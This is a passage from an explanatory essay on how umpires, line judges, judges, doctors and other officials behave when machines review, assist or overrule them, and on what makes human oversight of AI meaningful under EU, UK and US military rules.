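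Lee and colleagues addressed the measurement problem by recalculating where older pitches crossed the middle of the plate and adjusting for differences between the official zones. But they couldn't separate the effect of the new zone from the effect of possible reversals, because both began on the same day for every umpire. Umpires might have called fewer strikes under the new definition even if players couldn't challenge calls.

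After both changes, umpires still called the widest zone at a count of 3–0 (three balls and no strikes) and the tightest at 0–2, when one more strike would end the batter's turn. They had also given leading batters a tighter zone than other batters, but this gap narrowed in 2026.

Full automation did more to stop the strike zone from changing with the count. Fukai (2026), in *Lee & Ko*, summarises a study of Korean baseball by two of the same researchers. When Korean umpires made the calls, a borderline pitch was 17 percentage points less likely to be called a strike at 0–2 than at the start of the batter's turn. When the machine made the calls, the difference was 0.3 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

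### The rest of the game and the next one

The official strike zone doesn't change during a game, so comparing calls within games avoids the problem of the zone's new definition. Lee and colleagues used 59,076 pitches to compare each umpire's calls near one edge of the zone before and after a challenge there. They also compared reversed calls with upheld ones to separate the effect of being corrected from the effect of being challenged.

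After the machine changed a ball to a strike, showing that the umpire's zone had been too tight, the umpire's boundary at that edge moved outward on average over the rest of the game (p = 0.014). After the machine changed a strike to a ball, the boundary tended to move inward, but chance could easily explain this (p = 0.145). Neither kind of reversal clearly affected the other three edges or consistently changed sharpness. The estimates average all later pitches in the game, so they can't show whether an adjustment lasted a few pitches or several innings.

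Lee and colleagues found no evidence of either adjustment at the start of the umpire's next game, before the machine reversed another call (p = 0.996 after a zone that was too tight and 0.670 after one that was too wide). The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small lasting effect.

Forgetting a reversal may also be sensible. Even an umpire whose boundary is exactly right, and whose precision matches the 2026 average for fastballs, would wrongly call a ball on about 35 per cent of pitches half an inch inside the zone. One reversal is therefore weak evidence that the boundary is wrong, and an umpire who moved it permanently after each one would be reacting mostly to noise.

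The shift within games may be partly a statistical illusion. Suppose two pitches pass just inside the same edge of the strike zone, and the umpire has a 50 per cent chance of calling each one a strike. If the umpire calls the first a ball and the machine reverses it, the umpire has called no strikes on such pitches before the reversal. The second pitch still has a 50 per cent chance of being called a strike, so the zone appears to widen although the umpire hasn't changed.

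In Lee and colleagues' model, the reversed call counts as part of the "before" period. Each umpire's record at one edge in one game averages only about eight pitches, so that one wrong call can distort the earlier record and make an umpire seem to react to the reversal when he didn't. Comparing reversals with upheld challenges doesn't fully solve this, because an upheld call was correct and distorts the earlier record less. The false effect would appear only at the reviewed edge and only in the same game, which is the pattern they found. Umpires may still have reacted, but the result is less secure than its p-value suggests. The comparison of calls within tennis matches may have the same weakness.

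### Which mistakes players challenge

Players made an average of 4.3 challenges per game, so umpires got an immediate ruling on about 3 per cent of their calls. An umpire can't treat an unchallenged call as confirmed, because a player may have missed the mistake or decided to save the challenge.

Teams let many clear mistakes stand even when they had a challenge left. When a call was wrong by one to three inches, batters challenged about 19 to 30 per cent of the time, and the fielding side about 31 to 65 per cent. Lee and colleagues found that players' decisions followed the information they had at the time much more closely than the exact position of the pitch. Having one challenge left instead of two made little difference.

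Catchers were also right more often than batters, as mid-season figures from Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* show.

| Who challenged | Call they disputed | Challenges | Reversed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catcher | Ball | 2,296 | 1,363 | 59.4% |
| Pitcher | Ball | 92 | 32 | 34.8% |
| Batter | Strike | 2,064 | 978 | 47.4% |

The reversals therefore showed umpires 1,395 times that their zone was too tight and 978 times that it was too wide, a ratio of about three to two. But Lee and colleagues' error rates imply that, of every 100 fastballs near an edge in 2026, umpires wrongly called about 12 as strikes and only 8 as balls. Wrong strikes also outnumbered wrong balls for the other five pitch types in the study. These rates leave out pitches near the corners of the zone, so they don't cover every mistake. Still, an umpire who learned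 only from reversals could conclude that the zone should be wider when it was already too wide.

Players get only partial information too. In Korea, where the machine calls every pitch, some teams have used numbered boards or hand signals from the dugout to show players where pitches went. American players see the machine's call only when someone challenges the umpire's.

### Learning the zone or avoiding reversals

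Umpires learn from being overruled if they get better at telling balls from strikes or apply a more accurate strike zone, but not if they only shift towards whichever mistake is less likely to be reversed.

There is little sign so far that reversals taught umpires to see pitches better. They saw pitches about as well in 2026 as the earlier trend predicted, and they had been improving long before players could challenge their calls. Their accuracy had already reached a record 92.83 per cent in 2025, according to FanGraphs' *Your Final Pre-Robo-Zone Umpire Accuracy Update*. However, one season may be too short for a change in perception to appear.

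Umpires most likely called a smaller zone because they were adopting the new official one. A simple wish to avoid reversals doesn't explain the change either. The fielding side challenged more of the mistakes that hurt it, so wrongly calling a ball was more likely to bring a reversal than wrongly calling a strike. Umpires who wanted to avoid being overruled should therefore have called more strikes, but they called fewer.

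Some reversals may be worse for an umpire than others, though. At a game in Cincinnati in March, the home crowd roared when the machine reversed two straight third-strike calls by umpire C.B. Bucknor against the same batter (Front Office Sports, 2026). Players challenged eight of his calls that day, and the machine reversed six. An umpire who dreaded such a scene might avoid calling doubtful third strikes. But Lee and colleagues found that the boundary also moved inward at 3–0 and 0–0, when a strike can't end the batter's turn, so that dread can't be the whole explanation.

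There is some evidence of deflection within games. Almog and colleagues cite a working paper by Michopoulos, Newberry and colleagues, *Avoiding Being Caught* (2026), as evidence that uneven challenge pressure can shift umpires' decision thresholds. Pressure could become uneven if, for example, one team ran out of challenges. While that team was batting, nobody could dispute a wrong strike, but the fielding team might still be able to dispute a wrong ball. An umpire trying to avoid a reversal would call doubtful pitches strikes, then call them balls when the teams switched sides. Learning the new zone wouldn't make an umpire's threshold move back and forth like this.

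Razzball, a fantasy-baseball site, found that about five more wrong calls per hundred stood against teams with no challenges left than against teams with both challenges. It concluded that this happened because these teams could no longer challenge mistakes, not because umpires were biased against them. But comparing overall error rates could miss a shift in the umpires' threshold for calling strikes, because an increase in wrongly called strikes can offset a decrease in wrongly called balls.

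## Embarrassment, resentment and reduced effort as explanations

Tennis and baseball records show how officials' calls changed once a machine could reverse them, but not why. The reason matters when designing a review system. Sending corrections privately might help officials who dread being corrected on the big screen, but it would do nothing for officials who have stopped concentrating because they expect the machine to catch their mistakes.

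### Six accounts and what they predict

Embarrassment at a public correction is the most obvious of at least six plausible explanations. People may also resent losing the final say. Psychologists call this reactance. When someone takes away a freedom, people want to reassert it, sometimes by holding more firmly to their position. Or they may put in less effort because they expect the machine to catch their mistakes.

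Officials might instead learn from the corrections. They might also avoid whichever mistake is hardest to fix, such as a wrong "out" call in tennis, after which the umpire has to decide whether to replay the point. Someone who follows a machine's recommendation can also put some of the blame on it if the decision turns out badly.

| Explanation | Prediction | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Embarrassment | The change shrinks when nobody else sees the correction | Show some corrections in private |
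| Resentment | People resist a binding correction more than identical advice | Vary only who has the final say |
| Safety net | People judge less accurately during review and recover when it stops | Switch review off for some sessions and tell people |
| Learning | People judge more accurately, and the gain outlasts the review | Switch review off and keep measuring |
| Troublesome remedy | Mistakes shift towards the kind that is easier to put right | Change the remedy and keep the review |
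| Cover | People follow a recommendation that tells them nothing new | Add a recommendation without adding information |

Ordinary records rarely show which of these explanations is right. After a machine reverses a wrong "out" call, officials will be readier to call the next close ball in, whether they are embarrassed, have learned something or hate replayed points. Only a resentful official might call it out in defiance. Tennis crews shifted their calls away from the mistake that the machine had just reversed. This counts against open defiance, although people can resent a correction and still comply with it.

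The tennis figures fit poorly with the simplest version of the embarrassment account. Almog and colleagues found that review corrected a larger share of wrong "in" calls than of wrong "out" calls. Officials who knew this and minded every reversal equally would have called fewer doubtful balls in, but they called more in. Either they found a reversed "out" call more embarrassing than a reversed "in" call, or they were avoiding the argument over the replay. The researchers say their design can't separate these mechanisms.

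Comparing umpires' calls before and after baseball introduced challenges is unreliable, because the official strike zone shrank on the same day. The comparison would otherwise help separate these explanations, since the machine's ruling replaces the umpire's whether the original call was a ball or a strike, and the remedy therefore gives umpires no reason to favour either. Isolating one explanation therefore requires an experiment.

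### When other people can see the reliance

David Almog, one of the tennis researchers, has run two experiments on the fear of looking bad. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, Almog (2025) asked 220 online participants to sort 50 blurred pictures into categories such as "bear" and "bicycle". For each picture, they picked a category, saw an AI's recommendation and could then switch to it. Whether they earned a $5 bonus depended on their answer on one randomly chosen picture.

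Everyone had to join a short video call afterwards to hear whether they had won. Half the participants also knew the caller would review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare it with the average. The caller was a stranger whose opinion had no effect on their pay. Even so, the participants who expected this review switched in 4.5 percentage points fewer rounds than the others, and their accuracy was 2.7 percentage points lower. They gave about six fewer correct answers for every ten switches they avoided. They were also 55 per cent more likely to say the coming call made them uncomfortable.

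The effect could be larger among colleagues who will meet again, and people who hate video calls had probably declined to take part. But it is unclear what the participants wanted to hide, because the caller was going to report how often they had changed their answer, and a high figure would indicate many wrong first guesses as well as heavy reliance on the AI.

For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) moved the task to a real labour market by hiring 450 American freelancers through the website Upwork in July 2025, for $10 each. A human resources specialist would rate their results, and the firm would invite 30 per cent of the workers back at double the pay. Some workers knew that the specialist would see only their final accuracy, while others knew that the specialist would also see how often they had changed an answer after seeing the AI's recommendation.

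Workers whose AI use was visible switched to the AI's answer in 26.2 per cent of cases, compared with 30.5 per cent for those whose use was private. Their accuracy was also lower, at 76.4 per cent against 79.1 per cent. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers but got no more of them right. All the workers knew that the specialist was instructed to judge them only on their likely accuracy at the same task with the same AI. Telling some of them that the specialist knew about their good record on Upwork didn't help either.

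Almog then let workers choose which quality the firm would praise in public feedback on their profiles. When the feedback would also show whether their AI use was above average, the share who chose confidence in their own judgement more than doubled. They seem to have worried more about looking unsure of themselves than about looking lazy or unskilled.

Freelancers who hid their reliance on the AI may have been protecting future income. Almog later asked rehired workers to rate one another, and paid them according to the accuracy of the person they were matched with. They marked a colleague down slightly more for accepting three extra AI recommendations than for giving one wrong answer. The video-call experiment is a cleaner test of embarrassment because its participants had no such financial reason to hide their reliance.

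An audience alone can evidently make people choose worse. But in both experiments the person made the final decision, and the onlooker saw how much that person had relied on a machine. In a line judge's case, the machine makes the final decision, and a crowd sees it reverse the call. To show that embarrassment drives the line judge's behaviour, researchers would need an experiment in which a machine reverses people's answers, sometimes in front of others and sometimes privately.

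### Whether it matters that the judge is a machine

The tennis study also couldn't show whether officials reacted to the machine or would have reacted to any reviewer. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) compared AI and human reviewers directly in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, although on a very different task. They asked 208 online workers to write captions for 20 pictures of everyday scenes. Some workers knew that ChatGPT would grade their captions, and others knew that a graduate student would. The best 30 per cent of captions for each picture, ranked separately for each kind of grader, earned a dollar.

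Workers with the AI grader wrote longer captions (an average of 251 characters, against 229) but spent less time on each (85 seconds, against 94). Judging mainly by whether they pasted in text, they were also nearly twice as likely to use outside tools such as chatbots. Their captions were worse than others of the same length by 12 to 21 per cent of a standard deviation, depending on who or what graded them. Outside help can't explain the lower quality, because captions written with it tended to be better.

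The comparison at equal length is harder to interpret than the time people spent or the pasting. The choice of grader changed how much people wrote, so it could also have changed which people wrote captions of a given length. The comparison also doesn't establish that the average caption was worse. The time and the pasting both suggest that people felt less need to make an effort, or to do the work themselves, when no person was going to read the captions.

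If that is right, the shame officials feel when Hawk-Eye reverses their calls on Centre Court may come mostly from the spectators and hardly at all from the machine. A machine that corrected officials without an audience might embarrass them less than a human supervisor would, but it might also give them less reason to try.

### Is there evidence of resentment?

An official who has had the last word for twenty years could plausibly resent being overruled by a machine. To test this, researchers would have to measure anger or resistance in professionals after a machine had overruled them, and ideally compare them with colleagues whom a human reviewer had overruled in the same way. Such measurements appear to be scarce. The tennis and baseball studies recorded officials' calls but did not measure how the officials felt.

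The closest evidence comes from professionals who could ignore the machine. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a researcher who interviewed 23 criminal judges and other legal officials in one American state reports that judges routinely disregarded a tool for predicting reoffending. They called it "useless", "boring" and "a waste of time", and some didn't know their courts were supposed to be using it. These comments show contempt, but the tool had not taken away the judges' power to decide, and they may simply have found it unhelpful.

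*Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) cites research in which judges and air traffic controllers worried about how AI assistance would affect the skills and responsibilities of their jobs. They were worried about being assisted by AI, not overruled by it, though the same worries might turn into reactance if the AI could overrule their decisions.

An experiment in the video game Minecraft gives some reason to doubt that people automatically resent being managed by a machine. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) had 382 players try to make an iron pickaxe in three ten-minute rounds. After each round, a manager rated the player as a beginner, intermediate or advanced, and the player earned nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents accordingly. Some managers were skilled human players. One AI manager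 applied human-written rules about how quickly a player should progress.

The rule-based AI paid workers about 18 cents a round, while human managers paid about 29. Yet workers under the AI felt treated just as fairly on average, and the experiment found no clear loss of motivation. Workers' sense of fairness depended heavily on whether the rating matched their opinion of themselves when a human managed them, but much less when the AI did. When human managers gave the ratings after seeing the AI's recommendation, workers again cared more about a mismatch. Dong and colleagues suggest that people are less likely to see disrespect in a low rating from a machine.

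However, workers had less reason for resentment than the pay gap suggests. The AI rated 88 per cent of performances as intermediate, and 61 per cent of workers had already described themselves that way, so many got the rating they expected. Much of the pay gap arose because human managers were generous, giving far more "advanced" ratings than the AI did. A harsher AI manager, which paid about 11 cents a round, did reduce workers' motivation and sense of fairness.

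The players were also mostly young men, and the experiment lasted about 40 minutes. More importantly, they decided how to make the pickaxe, and the manager never undid their work. The results are evidence against the idea that people resent any judgement by a machine, but they provide little evidence about how professionals react when a machine replaces a decision they have made.

### Sharing the blame with a machine

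In the evidence so far, onlookers have made people less willing to follow a machine. Under the cover account, onlookers should sometimes make people more willing to follow it, and Kentucky's bail courts provide a good test. Bail decisions set the conditions on which an arrested person can leave jail before trial. Kentucky judges could already see an algorithm's prediction of whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. In June 2011 the state added a recommendation not to demand money from defendants whose predicted risk was low or moderate.

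*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compared low- and moderate-risk defendants with high-risk defendants, for whom there was no such recommendation. Lenient decisions for the low and moderate groups rose by about 50 per cent after the recommendation was introduced. The recommendation depended only on the risk level, which the state calculated as before, so a judge who used the algorithm purely for information should not have changed their decisions.

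Some of that rise occurred because the new policy also required judges to consider the predictions, which a few had been ignoring. Albright estimated that judges had already used the predictions in about 80 per cent of cases. After allowing for this, she attributed a rise of 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases to the recommendation itself. As a further check, she looked at people facing minor charges with no previous convictions, missed court dates or other risk factors. Judges learn nothing new about these people from a "low risk" label, but lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points.

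In the 2025 version, Albright suggested that recommendations reduce a judge's liability. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can share the blame with whoever designed it. In a later abstract, she wrote only that the results fit a change in "the cost of certain decisions".

The Kentucky judges may have wanted protection from blame, but they may also have wanted to avoid explaining why they had departed from state policy. McLaughlin and Spiess allow for either motive in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022), a mathematical model in which a recommendation acts as a default and departing from it has a downside for the decision-maker. The Kentucky data show that a recommendation can change decisions without changing what the judge knows, but they don't show which motive the judges had.

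Judges need cover most when voters are paying attention. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before an election, judges seeking another term became much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants. They went back to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct changed little. These judges may have used the algorithm as cover, or they may have wanted to look tough and would have detained these defendants whatever it recommended.

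Scrutiny made freelancers follow the machine less and judges follow it more, probably because their observers saw different things. The specialist on Upwork saw how often a worker had relied on the AI. Voters rarely know how a judge used an algorithm, but they may well hear about a released defendant who commits a crime. Making a decision more visible could therefore reduce or increase reliance on a machine, depending on whether observers see that reliance or the decision's consequences.

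An AI also shields a person from blame only if other people accept the excuse. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in which 1,801 participants were told about a two-member bank lending team that had made a mistake, such as rejecting applicants in a discriminatory way. The story did not show which member was at fault. Participants gave the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility, on a 100-point scale, when the other member was an AI than when it was a second person, even when they imagined themselves as that human.

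The researchers argue that people think an AI has little freedom to act differently, so they hold responsible the person who could have questioned it. Their evidence comes from hypothetical cases in one industry, and they did not register their plans in advance.

Judges who use an algorithm to deflect blame may still get some protection, despite this result. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI partner with a human one, not with working alone, so an AI may deflect less blame than a colleague but still deflect some. Kentucky's recommendation also came from an official policy, and the people who wrote it could take some of the blame.

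### Does a safety net make people careless?

An official whose decisions are reviewed by an algorithm has no recommendation to blame for mistakes, but could still make less effort and rely on the machine to correct them. Tennis officials showed no overall loss of accuracy, but the crowd saw every successful challenge. Fear of exposure may have kept officials alert while the prospect of correction tempted them to relax, and the two effects could have cancelled out. The result may not hold in jobs without that exposure, such as that of a shop assistant whose till silently corrects mistakes.

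The best-known evidence that people reduce their effort comes from an older experiment in which the AI gave advice and the person made the final decision. For the 2022 paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés with the help of AI. The recruiters judged the applicants' mathematical ability, which researchers could check against scores from an international test of adult skills, according to a passage quoted in Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* (2024).

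Dell'Acqua's mathematical model predicted that recruiters would put in less effort as the AI improved, sometimes so much less that the combined results of recruiter and AI would get worse. According to an account of the findings on Big Think, recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé, made worse assessments and didn't improve with practice, while those with the weaker AI stayed more critical.

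The same reasoning could apply to officials under algorithmic review, since they have less reason to be careful when a machine may correct their mistakes. But a recruiter's lapse went straight into the final assessment, while a reviewed official's lapse may be harmless or may be shown on a screen to thousands of people. The experiment therefore makes the safety-net account plausible but does not show how officials would behave.

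People can do worse work alongside AI without putting in less effort. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly gave some customer service agents at the Chinese shopping company Alibaba an AI assistant that diagnosed problems and drafted replies. On average, agents with the assistant worked faster and got better ratings. But those whom customers had previously rated in the top fifth got worse ratings, and more of their customers came back with the same problem within three days.

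Agents at Alibaba handle several chats at once. When the top agents used the assistant, they spent longer away from each chat and replied more slowly in its later stages. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted a routine that had worked well. A manager who blamed laziness would probably monitor the agents more closely, which would not restore the routine.

### When the help is taken away

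Two studies of experienced professionals found that their performance did not recover as soon as the machine was removed. It should have if they had relaxed only because the machine was there to catch their mistakes.

In *Essays on Human Capital*, Cho (2024) studied professional baseball umpires whose leagues gave them robot assistance with ball and strike calls and later withdrew it. The umpires were more accurate with the robot, but after it was withdrawn their accuracy fell substantially below its original level, among both highly skilled and inexperienced umpires. Accuracy fell more among umpires who had used the robot for longer, and those who had used it for a full season had not completely recovered by the end of the next season.

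Cho used the 2020 season, which the leagues cancelled because of COVID-19, to test whether lack of practice explained the decline, and concluded that a break from calling pitches couldn't account for all of it. Umpires may also have grown used to the robot's strike zone and gone on applying it, but that wouldn't explain why they got worse at judging whether a runner was safe at a base. Working with the robot may have weakened a more general habit of concentration.

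The medical study concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI tool to help spot adenomas. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. The comparison covered more than 1,400 examinations, according to The Lancet's *Routine AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in health professionals*.

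Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 per cent of the later ones. HMP Global Learning Network reported the fall as six percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), which is a relative decline of about a fifth. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that they had expected a small effect at most.

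The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics over those months could have contributed. The lower detection rate also doesn't prove that doctors missed more adenomas, because the later patients may have had fewer. Patients aged 60 or over had 3.6 times the odds of a detected adenoma, so even a modest change in the mix of patients could affect the rate. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for everything. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that other studies need to confirm the effect.

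"Deskilling" may also be the wrong word, because three months is a short time in which to lose an ability built up over thousands of procedures. The researchers suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it, which sounds more like a lapse of attention than a loss of knowledge. The AI was not strictly a safety net, though, because it was off during these examinations and could not have caught anything the doctors missed.

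Longer follow-up could help distinguish reduced attention from lost skill. Attention might return within days if somebody reminded the doctors that they were working alone, while a lost skill would take practice to regain. The umpires Cho studied took more than a season to recover, which suggests a loss of skill, at least in baseball.

Both groups had a machine's help while they worked. An umpire under the 2026 challenge rules, however, still judges every pitch unaided before anyone can appeal to the machine, and so keeps practising. This is a reason to expect algorithmic review to erode skill less than assistance does. A league could test this by suspending challenges for a few weeks and comparing umpires' accuracy with their records from before 2026, if it measured both periods against the same strike zone.

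## What makes a human check more than a formality

Human oversight is meaningful when the person has a real chance of noticing the machine's mistakes and is free to correct them. This requires evidence that doesn't come from the machine, enough time to examine it, the competence to judge it, the authority to reverse the machine's decision, and no penalty for doing so. An inspector can check all of these conditions without asking anyone how carefully they work.

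*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar list by Sterz and colleagues, in which effective overseers need the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own behaviour (they aren't exhausted or drunk, for instance) and the motivation to do the job properly. Motivation is hard to observe, but overseers will tend to lose it if they are punished for making corrections or have no time to make them.

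### An official with 60 seconds per case

Suppose software at a benefits office recommends whether to stop a claimant's payments, and an official must approve each recommendation before it takes effect. She handles 480 cases in an eight-hour day, so she has one minute for each.

| Condition | How to test it | What an inspector might find |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence | Hide the software's output and see whether she can still decide the case | Her screen shows a risk score and three reasons, all from the software. The claimant's bank statements are in another system |
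| Time | Time a colleague who checks a case properly | Opening and reading the statements takes four minutes |
| Competence | Give her old cases with known answers and no software | She gets most of them right |
| Authority | Follow a reversal and see whether it takes effect | Payments continue as she decided |
| No penalty | Compare what happens after an approval and after a reversal | A reversal needs a written justification, and she still has to meet her daily target |

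The office could truthfully tell a regulator that a competent person with full authority approves every decision. But if the reviewer takes 30 seconds to read each of the software's 480 summaries, she spends four hours on them, and in the other four hours she can open the statements in only 60 cases. If the software is wrong 5 per cent of the time, it makes 24 errors a day. If she chose the 60 cases at random, she would properly examine about three of those errors. She could do better by choosing suspicious cases, but only if the software's summaries contain some sign of its errors.

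Halving her caseload would let her check three cases in eight instead of one in eight. If moving the statements onto her main screen cut the extra check from four minutes to one, she could check half the cases without the office hiring anyone.

### What European and British law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit decisions and policing (European Commission, *Article 14*). The companies that develop these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

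These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the oversight duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed areas such as employment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have to meet EU safety law, such as medical devices.

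British law takes a different approach, and the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has drafted guidance on it. The table compares Article 14 with the criteria in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM is automated decision-making).

| Condition | EU, Article 14 | UK, ICO's draft criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence | Overseers can interpret the output correctly | Reviewers take into account the data and factors behind the decision |
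| Time | Not mentioned | The review comes early enough to change the outcome, but there is no minimum length |
| Competence | Overseers understand what the system can and can't do | Reviewers have training in the system's logic, limits and risks |
| Authority | Overseers can disregard, override or reverse the output, or stop the system | Reviewers have discretion and authority to alter the decision |
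| No penalty | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Both lists are strongest on competence and authority, which the official at the benefits office already has. A separate article of the AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give their overseers "necessary support". This could include time, but the article doesn't specify how much.

Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness is probably not enough, since explaining the bias to Skitka's students didn't reduce their omission errors. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the law puts too much of the responsibility on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Providers can add on-screen warnings, but they don't control contextual factors such as caseload, which the employer sets.

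Regulators may also struggle to tell whether a company has complied. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), traditional compliance tests can't easily check whether oversight is effective. An inspector can test a stop button by pressing it, but has to watch people at work to find out whether they would know when to use it.

The older European rule is Article 22 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the GDPR. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions that other laws authorise. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest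 the result.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If one click by an employee were enough to take a decision outside that category, any company could easily avoid the rule. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice partly closed this gap in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to sign a contract. The European Commission's proposals to simplify EU digital law would have weakened Article 22, but a draft compromise among member states dropped that change, according to *The Digital Omnibus* by the digital rights group EDRi. In July 2026, EDRi reported that the wider changes to the GDPR were still before the Council and Parliament.

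Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement". This part of the Act has been fully in force since 5 February 2026. A solely automated decision can still be legal, but the organisation must tell people about it and let them contest it and obtain human intervention. The limits are tighter when the decision uses sensitive data, such as health records.

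The ICO's draft applies its criteria to every decision about a person. Spot checks aren't enough, because some people's cases would get no meaningful review. At the benefits office, the 420 cases a day in which the official reads only the software's summary would probably fail these criteria.

The ICO reports in *Meaningful human involvement* that most of the employers it examined thought their recruitment software only supported decisions, when the evidence suggested that it was making them. In its example, a hiring manager sees each candidate's answers and a red, amber or green score. She was trained to review everyone. She reads the green candidates' answers, which gives them a meaningful review, but only glances at the red candidates before rejecting them. The ICO classes those rejections as solely automated, even though she clicked the button and could have read the answers.

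The same Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human being an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. Apparently, a decision would not count as entirely automated if an officer had this opportunity but never used it.

The ICO once paid more attention to penalties. In 2019 it wanted reviewers to be confident that they wouldn't be penalised for overriding a system, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). It also wanted organisations to look for reviewers who routinely agreed with the system and couldn't show that they had genuinely assessed its output.

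### What military policy requires

The American rule, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that can cover a weapon that picks its own targets. Its requirements for the equipment are easier to test. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls readily, see the system's status, and follow clear procedures for turning its functions on and off. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or ask for further human input.

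Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. But the directive exempts some weapons that an operator supervises, including those that defend bases and ships against attacks that are very fast or arrive in large numbers. Patriot air-defence batteries are used this way. There are good reasons not to slow down a ship's last defence against a missile, but the exemption means high-level review is lightest where the operator has the least time.

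Congress may make the central phrase more specific. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that requires a means for operators to intervene or halt an attack, manual control as a fail-safe, and records of how the system selected its targets. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill would also set up a database of failures and near misses. The database could be the most useful part, because it would provide evidence of how often operators catch a system's errors. The draft assigns the Pentagon's testing office to check that weapons work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

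The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is a set of voluntary commitments that nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. As Kahn and colleagues quote it, the declaration asks states to train people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". Training can make these people competent, but it can't give them time or independent evidence.

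### Green's objection

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies from around the world and criticizes them for assuming that people can spot and correct an algorithm's errors, when the evidence suggests that people mostly can't. It argues that the policies therefore do harm by making faulty or unjust systems look safe. A government can answer complaints about a bad algorithm by pointing to the official who approves its output, without ever having to show that the algorithm should be in use.

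Green proposed shifting the burden of proof to the agency, which would have to show in advance that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and that evidence supports its plan for human oversight. The public or its representatives could then reject the proposal.

The first criticism is too sweeping, because the call workers in Allegheny County and the people classifying bird pictures caught many of their machines' errors. But these cases support Green's proposal, because they show that an agency has to test its own reviewers on its own task before relying on them.

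Defenders of Article 14 can answer the second criticism by pointing to the text of the AI Act, which describes oversight as a way to deal with risks that remain after the other requirements for high-risk systems, including accuracy and data quality. The Act doesn't treat oversight as a replacement for a good system. A claimant who receives a wrong decision also gains something from a legal right to human intervention, even if the reviewer is mediocre. If the requirement were abolished, the government might keep using the algorithm anyway.

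Still, Article 14 does not require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch. Until someone measures this, an office like the one above can use its official as evidence of safety in the way Green describes. His objection is strongest against rules that require only that a person be present or have an opportunity to intervene.

### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish was more concerned about the person doing the checking. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compared human operators to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. She argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest person can absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve was stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the valve had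 received the signal to close. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators who had misread the situation.

A later case shows how hard it can be to divide the blame. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The only person in the car was a safety driver whose job was to take over when necessary. Prosecutors decided Uber was not criminally liable and charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

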